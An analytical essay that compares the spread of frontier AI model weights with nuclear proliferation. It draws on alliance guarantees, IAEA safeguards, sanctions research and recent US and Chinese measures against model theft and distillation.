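The formula assumes that one holder's leak has no bearing on another's, so it may overstate or understate the chance of at least one leak. If all five holders use the same faulty software, or one intelligence service targets them all together, their leaks will tend to coincide. In the extreme case where either all five leak or none does, the three-year chance falls to 14 per cent, the same as for a single holder. But an intruder who needs only one copy might attack the weakest holder and then stop, so two leaks would rarely happen together. In the extreme case where they never do, the chance rises to 71 per cent. Each holder's own risk is the same in all these cases, but it may not stay at 5 per cent a year, since a better model is a more attractive target.

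How far a leaked model spreads also depends on who gets the file. If someone posts it publicly, anyone can get it at once. If a state steals it and guards it, five holders become six. If every leak added one new holder, with the same 5 per cent annual chance of leaking in turn, the number of holders would grow by about 5 per cent a year and take 14 years to double. That would give governments time to respond, and a determined government might persuade the sixth holder to keep the file to itself.

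These calculations apply to holders who are trying to keep their weights secret. Mistral instead promised on 6 October to publish the weights of Large 4 by the end of the month, and it did. Once one developer publishes its weights, anyone can get a model of that ability, however carefully the others guard theirs.

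## Alliance guarantees and access to an ally's AI

Export controls made nuclear weapons harder to get. The United States also tried to reduce its allies' desire for them through the "nuclear umbrella", a promise to defend those allies, with its own nuclear weapons if necessary. If something similar worked for AI, a government that could use an ally's best model would have little reason to get its own copy.

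An alliance can discourage a member from building nuclear weapons in two ways. A state that expects a nuclear ally to fight for it has less need of a bomb. A state that relies on American troops for its defence would also be in trouble if they left, so Washington can threaten to withdraw them. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, finds this threat puzzling, because if allies become interested in the bomb for fear of abandonment, a threat to abandon them ought to make them more interested.

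### When a threat to leave can work

An ally always has some reason to doubt a nuclear state's promise to defend it. A nuclear state has to put the defence of its own territory first, so it gives its partners a nuclear commitment rather than a guarantee (Luebkemeier, 2025). Nobody can force the protector to keep that commitment, and keeping it could lead to the destruction of one of its own cities.

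An example with invented numbers shows how such doubt affects both mechanisms. Score an ally's safety at 100 if its protector is certain to come, and at 0 if it has neither a protector nor a bomb. Its own bomb would be worth 60 whenever the protector stayed away, and would cost the equivalent of 20 in money and trouble. If *p* is the chance, in the ally's eyes, that the protector would come, then

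*gain from building, if the protector stays in the alliance = 60 × (1 − p) − 20*

*gain from building, if the protector leaves = 60 − 20 − 100 × p*

| Ally's confidence in the promise | Gain if the protector stays | Gain if the protector leaves | What the ally does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −8 | −40 | does not want a bomb |
| 50% | +10 | −10 | starts work, stops when threatened |
| 30% | +22 | +10 | builds whatever the protector does |

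So Lanoszka's puzzle has an answer only for allies in the middle row, which doubt the promise enough to want a bomb but still value it too much to lose it. Even with these allies, the threat can backfire. If hearing it cuts the ally's confidence in the promise from 50 per cent to below 40, the ally goes ahead with the bomb.

### What the statistics show

Raw counts can't show whether the American nuclear umbrella discourages proliferation, because the threats that lead governments to seek a protector also lead them to consider a bomb. Taken alone, the counts make the umbrella look ineffective. Twelve of the 27 American clients during the Cold War explored or pursued nuclear weapons, according to Miller's (2016) review of an article by the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy (*Article Review 50*). Lanoszka notes that the United States was aligned with more than half of the thirty or so states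 that ever considered a bomb, while only three of them (China, North Korea and Romania) had defence pacts with the Soviet Union.

Bleek and Lorber (2014), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combined a statistical analysis of many states with a study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They concluded that guarantees significantly reduce a state's tendency to seek nuclear weapons. Reiter (2014), in *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, examined the parts of a guarantee separately. He found strong evidence that foreign nuclear weapons stationed on a state's soil reduce its motive to build its own, very limited evidence that alliances do, and no evidence that foreign troops do. He also notes that some threatened states refuse to host such weapons because they fear their protector will drag them into a war.

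The measures that reassure an ally may differ from those that deter its enemy. Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*, studied armed conflict instead of proliferation and found almost the reverse of Reiter's result. An alliance with a nuclear state did more to prevent attacks than nuclear weapons stationed on the ally's territory.

All these results are less certain than the word "significant" suggests, because an ally's pursuit of a bomb can affect the guarantee it receives. Phillips, in *Securing guarantees*, argues that proliferation can strengthen a great power's commitment, because the protector offers more to an ally that is moving towards a bomb. Strong guarantees would then appear in the data alongside allies with nuclear ambitions and look less effective than they are. Guarantees could also look more effective than they are,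 if protectors give their firmest promises to allies that have already agreed to abstain.

Scholars also disagree about which states tried to get nuclear weapons. *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work*, a draft paper by Narang (2014), lists Japan, Taiwan and South Korea as states that did not pursue them, in large part because of their American alliances. Lanoszka says South Korea clearly intended to get them and Taiwan had a programme. Because there are so few programmes to study, reclassifying these two countries could change a study's result.

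### Germany, South Korea and Taiwan

West Germany had everything Reiter measured: a treaty, hundreds of thousands of American troops, and American nuclear weapons that its own soldiers could handle, yet it was still interested in a bomb. Its fear of abandonment grew after July 1956, when rumours spread that President Eisenhower would cut the US Army by a third. Soon afterwards it joined France and Italy in a project to develop nuclear weapons. Charles de Gaulle cancelled the project when he returned to power in 1958.

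Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* traces West German policy from 1954 to 1969 and concludes that a security guarantee alone was not enough to restrain Bonn. Washington also had to threaten to withdraw its military protection and promise to maintain it if Bonn complied. Miller finds this convincing but asks what the reassurance consisted of. Troops and consultation were apparently not enough, since Bonn showed interest in the bomb again after President Johnson dropped the Multilateral Force, a plan for a nuclear force that NATO members would run together. Lanoszka accepts that the alliance limited Bonn's choices but gives more credit for the outcome to domestic politics and concern for prestige.

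West Germany is also a difficult case for a well-known theory of when guarantees suffice. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs 2014) argues that a state needs both willingness and opportunity to get the bomb. Willingness requires a grave threat that no reliable ally covers, and opportunity requires enough power relative to the state's enemies. On this account, only very powerful states, and weak states without ironclad guarantees, have decided that the bomb was essential to their security. Pakistan fits this account. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016) opens with a 1974 remark by its prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, that Pakistan would not risk its economy on a nuclear programme if it had enough conventional arms, though he may have been bargaining for arms. Miller objects that the United States shared West Germany's only serious threat and gave it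 perhaps the strongest commitment in American history, so the theory implies that Bonn should never have been interested in the bomb. The theory is better at predicting which states acquire the bomb, and West Germany never acquired it.

President Nixon's unexpected decision to withdraw an American division prompted South Korea to start a nuclear weapons programme. The Ford administration shut the programme down between 1974 and 1976, helped by South Korea's dependence on foreign suppliers and on American trade and technology. Then Jimmy Carter proposed to withdraw all American ground troops. In mid-1977 a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that Washington could keep South Korea from building a bomb by giving it the same nuclear umbrella as Japan. The ambassador was baffled, because South Korea already had the umbrella, along with American nuclear weapons on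 its soil. A year later the CIA reported that South Korean nuclear researchers wanted to keep the option of a bomb open. Carter gave up the withdrawal, but South Korean scientists broke safeguards rules into the 1980s.

Lanoszka uses episodes like this to argue that allies judge a promise by the troops backing it. That seems to contradict Reiter, who found no effect from foreign troops. Both can be right if a steady troop presence has little effect on a government's nuclear policy but a sudden plan to withdraw has a large one.

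Taiwan was the hardest of the three to stop, although it was the most dependent. By the early 1970s it had a Canadian research reactor that could produce at least ten kilograms of plutonium a year, more than one significant quantity. In 1973 the United States got a West German firm's sale of reprocessing equipment cancelled. It later made Taiwan promise to end all work that could lead to weapons material, then discovered a secret enrichment programme and shut it down in 1978. President Chiang complained that the United States treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". In the 1980s Taiwanese scientists began building another laboratory for separating plutonium, and the United States learned about it from the deputy director of their institute, who was working for American intelligence. The defence treaty had lapsed by then, but the United States got the reactor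 closed by threatening to stop supplying it with heavy water.

| Ally | What raised its interest | What ended it, in Lanoszka's account |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | rumoured American troop cuts, 1956 | mostly domestic politics and prestige |
| Japan | prospect of American withdrawal from East Asia, late 1960s | mostly domestic politics |
| Australia | a pledge without troops, and Britain's withdrawal from the region | a new government with other priorities |
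| South Korea | withdrawal of an American division | American pressure, though some work continued |
| Taiwan | American rapprochement with China | American pressure and spying, over two decades |

Lanoszka concludes that preventing an ally's interest in the bomb is easier than ending it. His table of causes relies on records that are thin for East Asia, and Miller gives much more of the credit to American threats of sanctions. They agree, though, that in all five cases the ally worried about its protector, and that none of the five has a bomb.

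### Britain and France

Britain and France did build nuclear weapons. Britain is the weaker counter-example because it decided to build them in 1947, before NATO existed. Its leaders remembered facing Germany alone in 1940 and thought a great power had to have the bomb. A 1946 American law had also cut Britain off from the atomic secrets it had helped to produce.

France worked on its bomb while it was a NATO member. French leaders had seen Eisenhower decline to use nuclear weapons to help them in Indochina, and then side against them over Suez in 1956. In 1959 de Gaulle asked Eisenhower whether his successors would risk the devastation of American cities to keep Berlin, Brussels and Paris free. No American promise could settle that question. The United States also had little leverage over France, because by the 1960s the French economy was strong enough to put pressure on the dollar.

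Britain's economy was weaker, and it came to rely on American missiles. Britain was counting on the Skybolt missile, and when the Kennedy administration cancelled it, Britain had to negotiate for Polaris and promised to put its missile submarines into the Multilateral Force. Today its submarines carry American Trident missiles. Britain can still decide to fire them on its own, but it can't easily replace the United States as its supplier. The two allies had the same doubts but ended up with very different degrees of independence because Britain needed more from Washington.

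### The umbrella in 2026

Doubts about American guarantees have returned. The Pentagon's National Defense Strategy of January 2026 gave South Korea the main responsibility for deterring North Korea, with more limited American support. According to *France’s Nuclear Forces Bring In Neighbors to Keep Russia in Check*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, confidence in the American nuclear umbrella is waning in Europe, and France is offering a supplement.

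President Macron announced the plan, called forward deterrence, on 2 March 2026. France would consult partners about nuclear strategy, train with them and sometimes send its nuclear-capable Rafale jets to their bases. Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark joined at first. Norway followed in May and Finland in September, according to Defence24's *Britain escorts French nuclear strike. Nine more European allies could follow* (2026). British fighters escorted French aircraft in a simulated nuclear strike in October. In November France and Sweden trained together under the plan for the first time, as Ruitenberg (2026) reported in *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise*.

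The plan is a weak guarantee. France alone decides whether to fire, has never explicitly promised to defend anyone with its bombs, and keeps its "vital interests" deliberately vague. A former Pentagon official told the Journal that the plan was probably better than nothing but no substitute for American protection. The Baltic states, which are the most exposed to Russia, are outside it, though Defence24 expects that they would be interested (*Sweden exercises with French nuclear forces. Who is next?*, 2026). Finland's president said his country had no plans for nuclear weapons on its soil in peacetime but wanted to be informed and involved. The plan may not survive the French election of spring 2027 in a useful form, since Marine Le Pen, who leads the polls, has had warm relations with Vladimir Putin in the past.

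Sweden was on nearly every list of likely nuclear states around 1960, but it is now responding to a nuclear-armed neighbour by flying alongside another country's bombers. *German Nuclear Independence From Washington?* (Payne, 2026) found that some politicians of the right-wing AfD were calling for German nuclear weapons, while others wanted a European deterrent or talks with France. A second protector gives the others an alternative to a national bomb.

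South Korea wants the right to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, which would give it nuclear latency. Its current agreement with the United States doesn't allow it to do either without American consent. In November 2025 Washington also approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines. The first round of talks took place in June 2026. The Korea Times' *Korea expects faster progress in security talks with US* (2026) reported that the second, planned for July, still had no date, and The Korea Times' *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action* (2026) said that the talks were on hold at the end of October. In September Seoul told the IAEA that it wanted to discuss Article 14 of its safeguards agreement, which covers nuclear material for military uses other than explosives, such as submarine fuel. None of these steps is a decision to build a bomb, but fuel-making plants would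 shorten the time between such a decision and a weapon. The right to refuse consent is also part of the leverage Washington still has over Seoul.

The American deal with Saudi Arabia makes that hold harder to use. Signed on 22 July 2026, it lets American companies supply the kingdom with civilian nuclear technology for thirty years. Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) says the deal opens a route to enrichment in the kingdom, at first below 5 per cent and possibly up to 20 per cent after further review. The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, gave up enrichment in its 2009 agreement. President Trump says the Saudi deal does not allow enrichment, though Washington could approve it later. The deal also does not require the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote*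 (2026) reported on 4 December that the deal would take effect after 14 December unless both houses of Congress voted to stop it.

Saudi leaders have said they would seek a bomb if Iran got one. President Biden's version of the nuclear deal would have come with a formal American security guarantee, but Trump's does not. Saudi Arabia may therefore get the technology without the protection that has usually made allies less interested in using it to build weapons. Within days of the signing, the Korea Times editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) used the Saudi terms to argue for South Korea's nuclear fuel rights. A concession to one partner can lead others to demand the same, even when no one has built a weapon.

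According to the Perry World House paper, people in Japan now discuss both building nuclear weapons and sharing American ones. Sharing would strengthen the American guarantee, while a Japanese bomb would replace it. Dalton (2026) calls it wishful thinking that having their own nuclear weapons would solve the security problems of America's friends, and complains that supporters of "friendly" proliferation rarely address what a world with more nuclear-armed states would be like.

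### Could a state do without its own copy of a model?

For most purposes, using an ally's AI is a better substitute for owning a model than a nuclear guarantee is for owning a bomb. A nuclear guarantee is a promise to respond to a possible future attack, and the protected country can only guess whether its ally would keep it. A ministry that uses an American model to write software gets the software now and can check every day whether the service works.

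The American government is keen to supply its allies with AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete packages of American AI, including chips, cloud services, models and applications. OpenAI was already offering to help governments build data centres in their own countries. Such arrangements can give the customer anything from password access to a model to a copy of its weights, and they resemble the various nuclear bargains that the United States struck with its allies.

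| Arrangement | What the ally holds | What the supplier can still do | Nearest nuclear case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid access over the internet | an account | close it, and see the questions | the American umbrella |
| An American company's data centre on the ally's soil | the site, perhaps the chips | keep control of the weights | American warheads on British-owned Thor missiles |
| Licensed copy of the weights | the model as it stands | refuse newer versions | Britain's Trident missiles |
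| A model trained at home | the weights and the skills | refuse chips | the French arsenal |

The first arrangement leaves the fewest copies of the weights to steal, but an anxious ally will like it least. The arrangements further down the table reassure the ally more, but they put the weights in more places, which makes a leak more likely.

Access to an ally's AI has other limits. The supplier can read the questions unless the contract and the technology prevent it, which matters to an intelligence service. The supplier also chooses what the model will refuse. A developer worried about misuse may reserve the model's strongest hacking abilities for a short list of approved users, and an ally's military might want those abilities without explaining why. A nuclear umbrella avoids these problems because the protector keeps the weapon and the ally never needs to use it.

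A supplier can also cut off access far faster than a protector can bring its troops home. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week and suspended Ukrainian accounts on a service that supplies commercial satellite images. Companies can do it too. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers. Neither case involved a leading AI model, and Ukraine had no defence treaty with Washington, but any government that buys AI from abroad might lose access in a similar way.

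Several governments now pay for "sovereign AI", meaning models, data centres or both under national control. In August 2025 South Korea, which still needs American consent to enrich uranium, picked five teams to compete to build national models. A month later Switzerland's two federal technology institutes and its national supercomputing centre released a public model, Apertus. Such programmes are weaker evidence of distrust than a secret reprocessing plant would be, since governments also want better models in their own languages and support for local companies. They cause little diplomatic friction, because no treaty bars states from training models. A state can also keep buying American AI while it builds its own, so sovereign AI looks a lot like hedging.

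Fear of losing access is also a weaker restraint with AI than with the bomb, because an ally can quickly find a substitute. Without American protection, Taiwan would have faced years of danger before it could have had a bomb. A ministry that loses its American account can have an open-weight model running within days, and it loses only the difference between the two models. Suppose that a state's own model is worth 80 and costs 5, instead of the 60 and 20 in the earlier example. The ally now wants its own unless it is about 94 per cent sure of its supplier, up from 67 per cent. A threat to cut it off fails once its confidence falls below 75 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the bomb. The threat would work better if the best closed models were years ahead of anything free, because access would be worth more.

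### Friends and rivals

Even a perfect guarantee restrains only the states that receive it. The nuclear umbrella worked on West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, but the United States had nothing comparable to offer the Soviet Union in 1946 or China in 1964. Against its enemies it had supply controls, spying and threats. In the example, *p* might be anywhere from 30 to 95 per cent for an ally, but it is zero for a rival, which therefore gets the full benefit of its own bomb and loses no protection by building one.

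The most likely thieves of model weights are also rivals of the United States. A foreign intelligence service able to break into a leading American laboratory is more likely to work for China or Russia than for an ally such as Norway. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell their services in China, so Washington cannot threaten to withdraw access there. It could offer access in return for an agreement not to steal weights, which might satisfy companies that only want a good product. The offer would appeal much less to a government that wants to use the model for spying or cyberattacks, because the American supplier could monitor its queries and close its account in a crisis. A stolen copy is more useful to such a government than a subscription, even a subscription to a better model.

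Allied access can still help indirectly. An ally that is content with American models has less reason to train a rival, so there are fewer laboratories from which models could be stolen. It may also be more willing to guard its data centres and to restrict exports of chip-making machines, most of which come from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States.

An ally's wish for independence can spread AI models more widely than it spread nuclear weapons. When France built its own bomb, de Gaulle kept it for France alone and cancelled the joint nuclear weapons project with Germany and Italy. A European government that wants to avoid depending on American AI can turn to Mistral, whose largest model anyone can download. Mistral publishes its weights for commercial reasons, but they are as useful to Russia as to France.

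## Detection, sanctions and giving a capability up

The United States could not offer its rivals nuclear protection, and Taiwan kept working secretly towards a bomb even though it had that protection. In both cases Washington resorted to threats of punishment. Such threats depend on detection, because they work only on a government that expects to be caught.

### How inspectors find missing material

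IAEA inspectors check a plant much as an auditor checks a warehouse. For each accounting period they calculate

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Uranium and plutonium are lost only slowly through radioactive decay, so a site's opening stock, plus what came in and minus what went out, should about equal its closing stock. If a state has secretly taken some for a bomb, the closing stock will be smaller than that.

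There is nearly always a small gap between the recorded and measured amounts of plutonium, because nobody can measure exactly what is dissolved in tanks or stuck in pipes. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1 per cent measurement error would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so accounting alone could not rule out the loss of enough for several bombs. Inspectors therefore take stock more than once a year and add cameras and seals, which show whether anyone has moved or opened a container. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its older plant at Tokai was about 206 kilograms short after some 25 years of operation. It later attributed most of the shortfall to waste, decay and overestimates.

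Accounting also covers only the material inspectors know about. Iraq was a member of the NPT, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly checked the fuel for its research reactors and correctly found nothing missing. But Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium elsewhere, partly with large electromagnets, a method the Americans had used in the Second World War and then dropped as wasteful. Western intelligence did little better than the inspectors. When the bombing of Iraq began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear targets on their list, according to the US Air Force's later survey of the war. Inspectors eventually found more than twenty sites. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had also begun a crash plan to turn the safeguarded fuel into a bomb before the inspectors could react, but the war interrupted it.

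After this failure the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to places a state has not declared and lets them wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. Enrichment plants shed microscopic particles that are very hard to clean up. In 2003 inspectors in Iran found traces of highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared, and the agency traced much of it to second-hand centrifuge parts from Pakistan.

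Satellites and seismometers can monitor places that inspectors cannot visit. In 1977 the Soviet Union spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert and told the United States. Foreign pressure kept South Africa from using the site, but it still went on to build bombs. Seismic stations around the world recorded North Korea's first test in 2006, even though it was small. Seismometers, however, can detect a bomb only after a state has built and tested it.

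### Copying leaves nothing missing

All these methods detect physical activity that a weapons programme cannot avoid. Stealing a model involves much less of it. The developer still has its weights afterwards, so an inventory would show nothing missing, however many copies were taken.

So the developer has to catch the copying while it happens. Limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights gives it more time to do so. An outgoing limit of one megabyte a second would stretch the copying of Mistral Large 4 from 14 minutes to 12 days, giving security staff time to notice. The IAEA similarly times its inspections to catch a diversion before the state can finish a weapon. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing traffic for this reason. The limit would not stop an employee who can get a hard drive into the server room.

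A small deployment of a stolen model may show no outward sign. A server running the model draws the same power and gives off the same heat as one running a bank's software. A satellite could find a data centre big enough for a million copies, but its pictures would not show which model was running. An inspector would have to go in and examine the files, and the owner would probably treat that as spying.

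Copying is much easier to detect when a company sells the resulting model, because the developer it may have copied from can put the same questions to both models and compare the answers. In July 2026 a senior White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its new model, Kimi K3, according to *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026). If an intelligence service kept a stolen model for its own use, outsiders would have no answers to compare.

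Distillation also leaves a trace at the start, because the questions go to the developer's own servers. In September 2026 three American security agencies warned that Chinese companies were spreading their questions across AI providers and cloud platforms to avoid notice, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. China called the accusations unfounded. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign buyers have been purchasing logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. These buyers don't have to ask any questions themselves, so the developer sees only ordinary customers.

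Developers could share information about suspicious activity, since a pattern that looks harmless to one company may look odd when several compare their records. They have been cautious because they are competitors and their lawyers worry that sharing information could violate American antitrust law. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) argues that the antitrust agencies should issue guidance to settle the legal question, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014.

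### Why sanctions look useless

Detection matters only if a penalty follows. In the nuclear case the penalty was usually economic, and at first sight it worked badly. Fuhrmann, citing Miller's book in the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, reports that sanctions succeeded in three of 22 cases, or about 14 per cent, once a weapons programme had started.

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argued that this count leaves out most of what sanctions achieved. In 1976 Congress passed the Symington amendment, which cut off American aid to countries that traded in enrichment equipment without full IAEA safeguards. The Glenn amendment of 1977 extended the cutoff to trade in reprocessing equipment and to further states that set off a nuclear device. Presidents could waive the penalties in some circumstances, but a government considering a bomb now had to expect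 them. Miller holds that this credible threat kept states within the American sphere of influence from starting weapons programs. In his account, the sanctions that were imposed usually failed because only the most determined or least vulnerable governments were left to punish.

In an invented example, ten states value a bomb at 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, and American sanctions would cost each of them 55. A state starts a programme if it values the bomb at more than the cost of the sanctions it expects. Once sanctioned, it gives up the programme if it values the bomb at less than 55.

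| | States know the chance of sanctions is 20% | States know sanctions are certain |
|---|---|---|
| States that start | 9 | 5 |
| States sanctioned, on average | 1.8 | 5 |
| Of those, states that give up | 0.8 | 0 |
| Apparent success rate | 44% | 0% |
| States that end up with a bomb | 8.2 | 5 |

In this model, the certain threat of sanctions prevents three more bombs but makes sanctions look like a complete failure. Imposed sanctions succeed only against states that thought they would probably escape them. Fuhrmann draws the same conclusion about South Korea and Taiwan, which started their programmes before the new laws and then gave way. A state can also misjudge how much sanctions will hurt, for example by expecting them only from the United States and then facing them from many countries. Fuhrmann thinks this helps explain why Iraq backed down, and why Iran did for a time.

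In reality the cost of sanctions differs from state to state. Miller measures it by a state's dependence on the United States, meaning its trade, its economic and military aid, and any American troops on its soil. In his statistics, dependent states were less likely to pursue a bomb after 1976. The three best-known failures all fit this account in part:

- Pakistan started before the laws existed. Washington cut off aid in 1977 and again in 1979, then exempted Pakistan from the law in 1981 for the sake of its help in Afghanistan. The threat had stopped being credible. When the United States cut aid again in 1990, Pakistan already had the means to build a weapon.
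- North Korea had almost no trade with the United States and received most of its fuel from China, so American sanctions had little to take away.
- Iran broke with Washington in 1979, and American sanctions alone did not stop its enrichment work. After European countries also stopped buying its oil in 2012, it accepted limits in the agreement of 2015. President Trump left that agreement in 2018, and Iran later went far beyond the limits.

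Pakistan is the difficult case because it depended on American aid for much of the period. It supports Miller's point about credibility and shows how quickly credibility can disappear.

Reviewers who accepted this argument still raised problems with it. Fuhrmann points out that the NPT came into force in 1970, so comparing the years before and after 1976 may credit American laws with some of the treaty's effect. Miller controls for whether each state had joined, but the treaty may also have changed the behaviour of states that hadn't. Macdonald adds that exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group at about the same time. These are good reasons to doubt how much of the decline in new programmes the laws caused, but they don't undermine the selection effect, which would appear whichever penalty governments feared.

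Coe disputes the claim that rewards work less well than sanctions. He thinks rewards failed in France and Pakistan because both governments expected to get them whether or not they stopped, so the condition attached to the offers was no more credible than an empty threat.

### Bombing a programme

Some governments have preferred to destroy nuclear facilities. Israel bombed Iraq's French-built reactor in June 1981 and a nearly finished reactor in Syria in September 2007. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and they attacked Iran again in 2026.

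Supporters of the 1981 attack say it kept Saddam Hussein from getting plutonium. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that it did more harm than good. By her account, Iraq's nuclear effort had been drifting, and the attack persuaded Saddam to back a secret weapons programme, which inspectors later missed. Both claims could be right, since an attack can close the route a state is using and strengthen its wish to find another. Syria never rebuilt its reactor, but it had relied on North Korean help and fell into civil war less than four years after the reactor was bombed.

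Iran's case shows that using force after detection can reduce what inspectors are able to check. When the 2025 attacks began, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or about ten significant quantities. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency, and in the following months inspectors could not check where the material was. It is too early to say whether the attacks have delayed an Iranian bomb or made Iran more determined to build one.

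A strike on a data centre would also reduce what an AI programme could do, and replacing thousands of advanced chips could take a long time. But the strike would not destroy the model if the owner had kept a copy elsewhere.

### American measures against copying

By the end of 2026 the United States was trying to apply trade policy tools to AI models. Its first general step was a memorandum of 23 April 2026 by Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He wrote that foreign entities based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The memorandum imposed no penalty, but according to Just Security, Kratsios promised to share information with American companies, help them work out defences and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

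The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which two Republicans, Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, had introduced on 15 April. According to Just Security, the bill would give the government 180 days to identify the foreign entities that had extracted abilities from American models, and the firms that supplied them with fraudulent accounts. The government would publish their names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". A committee of officials would then vote on whether to put each one on the Entity List, and the president would be allowed, but not required, to freeze its property. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) puts the cost at about $35 million up to 2031.

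The bill does not appear to have become law. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November. Supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, list only chip proposals as candidates for that bill. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, in a House with a Democratic majority. A second bill, introduced in October, would only have a standards agency work with companies on voluntary defences against distillation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

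The Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology, requires no new law. In April the House China committee wanted the department to consider listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. On 23 November the department added seven companies in South-East Asia, including a subsidiary of Alibaba, but because of the risk that they would divert chips. Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that the previous additions were in October 2025. If so, the department listed nobody for distillation in the seven months after the memorandum.

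On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed adding AI technologies to its list of restricted exports and required companies to register such exports in the meantime. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that it is unclear what counts as exporting a model, since a model is not a physical item. Registration applies when a company sells the technology, licenses it abroad or comes under foreign control, so it does not cover theft.

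### Whom the measures could deter

Miller argues that a threat of sanctions works if the target believes it and has a lot to lose. The American threat against distillation is not very believable. The 1976 and 1977 laws worked because Congress had made penalties the default, whereas the model-theft bill would let a president do nothing. Just Security defends this discretion, arguing that a president can offer to withhold penalties in exchange for better behaviour. That makes sense for bargaining with a company that has already been caught, but the nuclear record suggests that hard-to-avoid penalties are better at deterring the next one. Pakistan, for example, kept developing nuclear weapons after American presidents waived sanctions against it.

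The Chinese laboratories also have less to lose than South Korea or Taiwan did. OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse to sell to them, and Washington already restricts the chips they can buy. Blacklisting would still hurt a large company with business abroad, as Alibaba's reaction in November suggests. *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*, in The Business Times, reported that Alibaba called the blacklisting of its subsidiary a mistake and promised to fight it by every legal means. A small laboratory that works mainly in China and gives its models away has much less to lose.

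The middlemen look easier to deter. The companies that resell accounts or rent out servers in Singapore or Malaysia need American suppliers, banks and customers, and many have no reason to help a Chinese laboratory except the fee. American criminal law can reach employees inside the United States. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. But neither commercial pressure nor American criminal law can reach a foreign intelligence service that steals model weights, and its government would probably deny the theft.

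Timing also makes sanctions a weaker threat against distillation than against a bomb programme. A bomb programme takes years, so sanctions can begin while the state still has something to gain by stopping. A distillation campaign can be over before the victim has finished investigating it, and later penalties don't remove what the new model has learned. For example, the White House accused Moonshot when Kimi K3 already existed.

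Other laboratories can then learn from the copy. Just Security cites an analysis which found that Chinese companies were using published techniques and open-weight releases to adopt abilities that a few laboratories had extracted. A laboratory that learns this way has never queried an American model, so the bill would not punish it. Punishing the laboratory that published the weights could also hurt Americans. Just Security notes that some American firms have built products on Chinese open-weight models, and that sanctions would raise difficult questions for them.

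### Giving the bomb up

Sanctions are meant to end when the target complies, so both sides need a way to show that it has. South Africa was able to show that it had given up its nuclear weapons. It had six finished bombs and part of a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk decided to end the programme. Technicians took the bombs apart, melted down the uranium and destroyed the designs before the country joined the NPT in 1991. After de Klerk announced this in 1993, IAEA inspectors had to check that there had been no more bombs. They used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to compare the uranium that went in with the enriched uranium and waste that came out. The totals did not match perfectly at first, but the agency eventually found no sign of a hidden bomb. South Africa kept the uranium under safeguards, so it still had some nuclear latency after giving up its weapons.

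For Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan the process was simpler, because their warheads went to Russia. Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range warheads, Kazakhstan about 1,400 and Belarus about 80, and the last left in November 1996. Moscow kept control of the launch codes throughout, so the three governments gave up weapons they could not readily use. The Russians could count the warheads as they arrived, and each transfer left the sender with one fewer.

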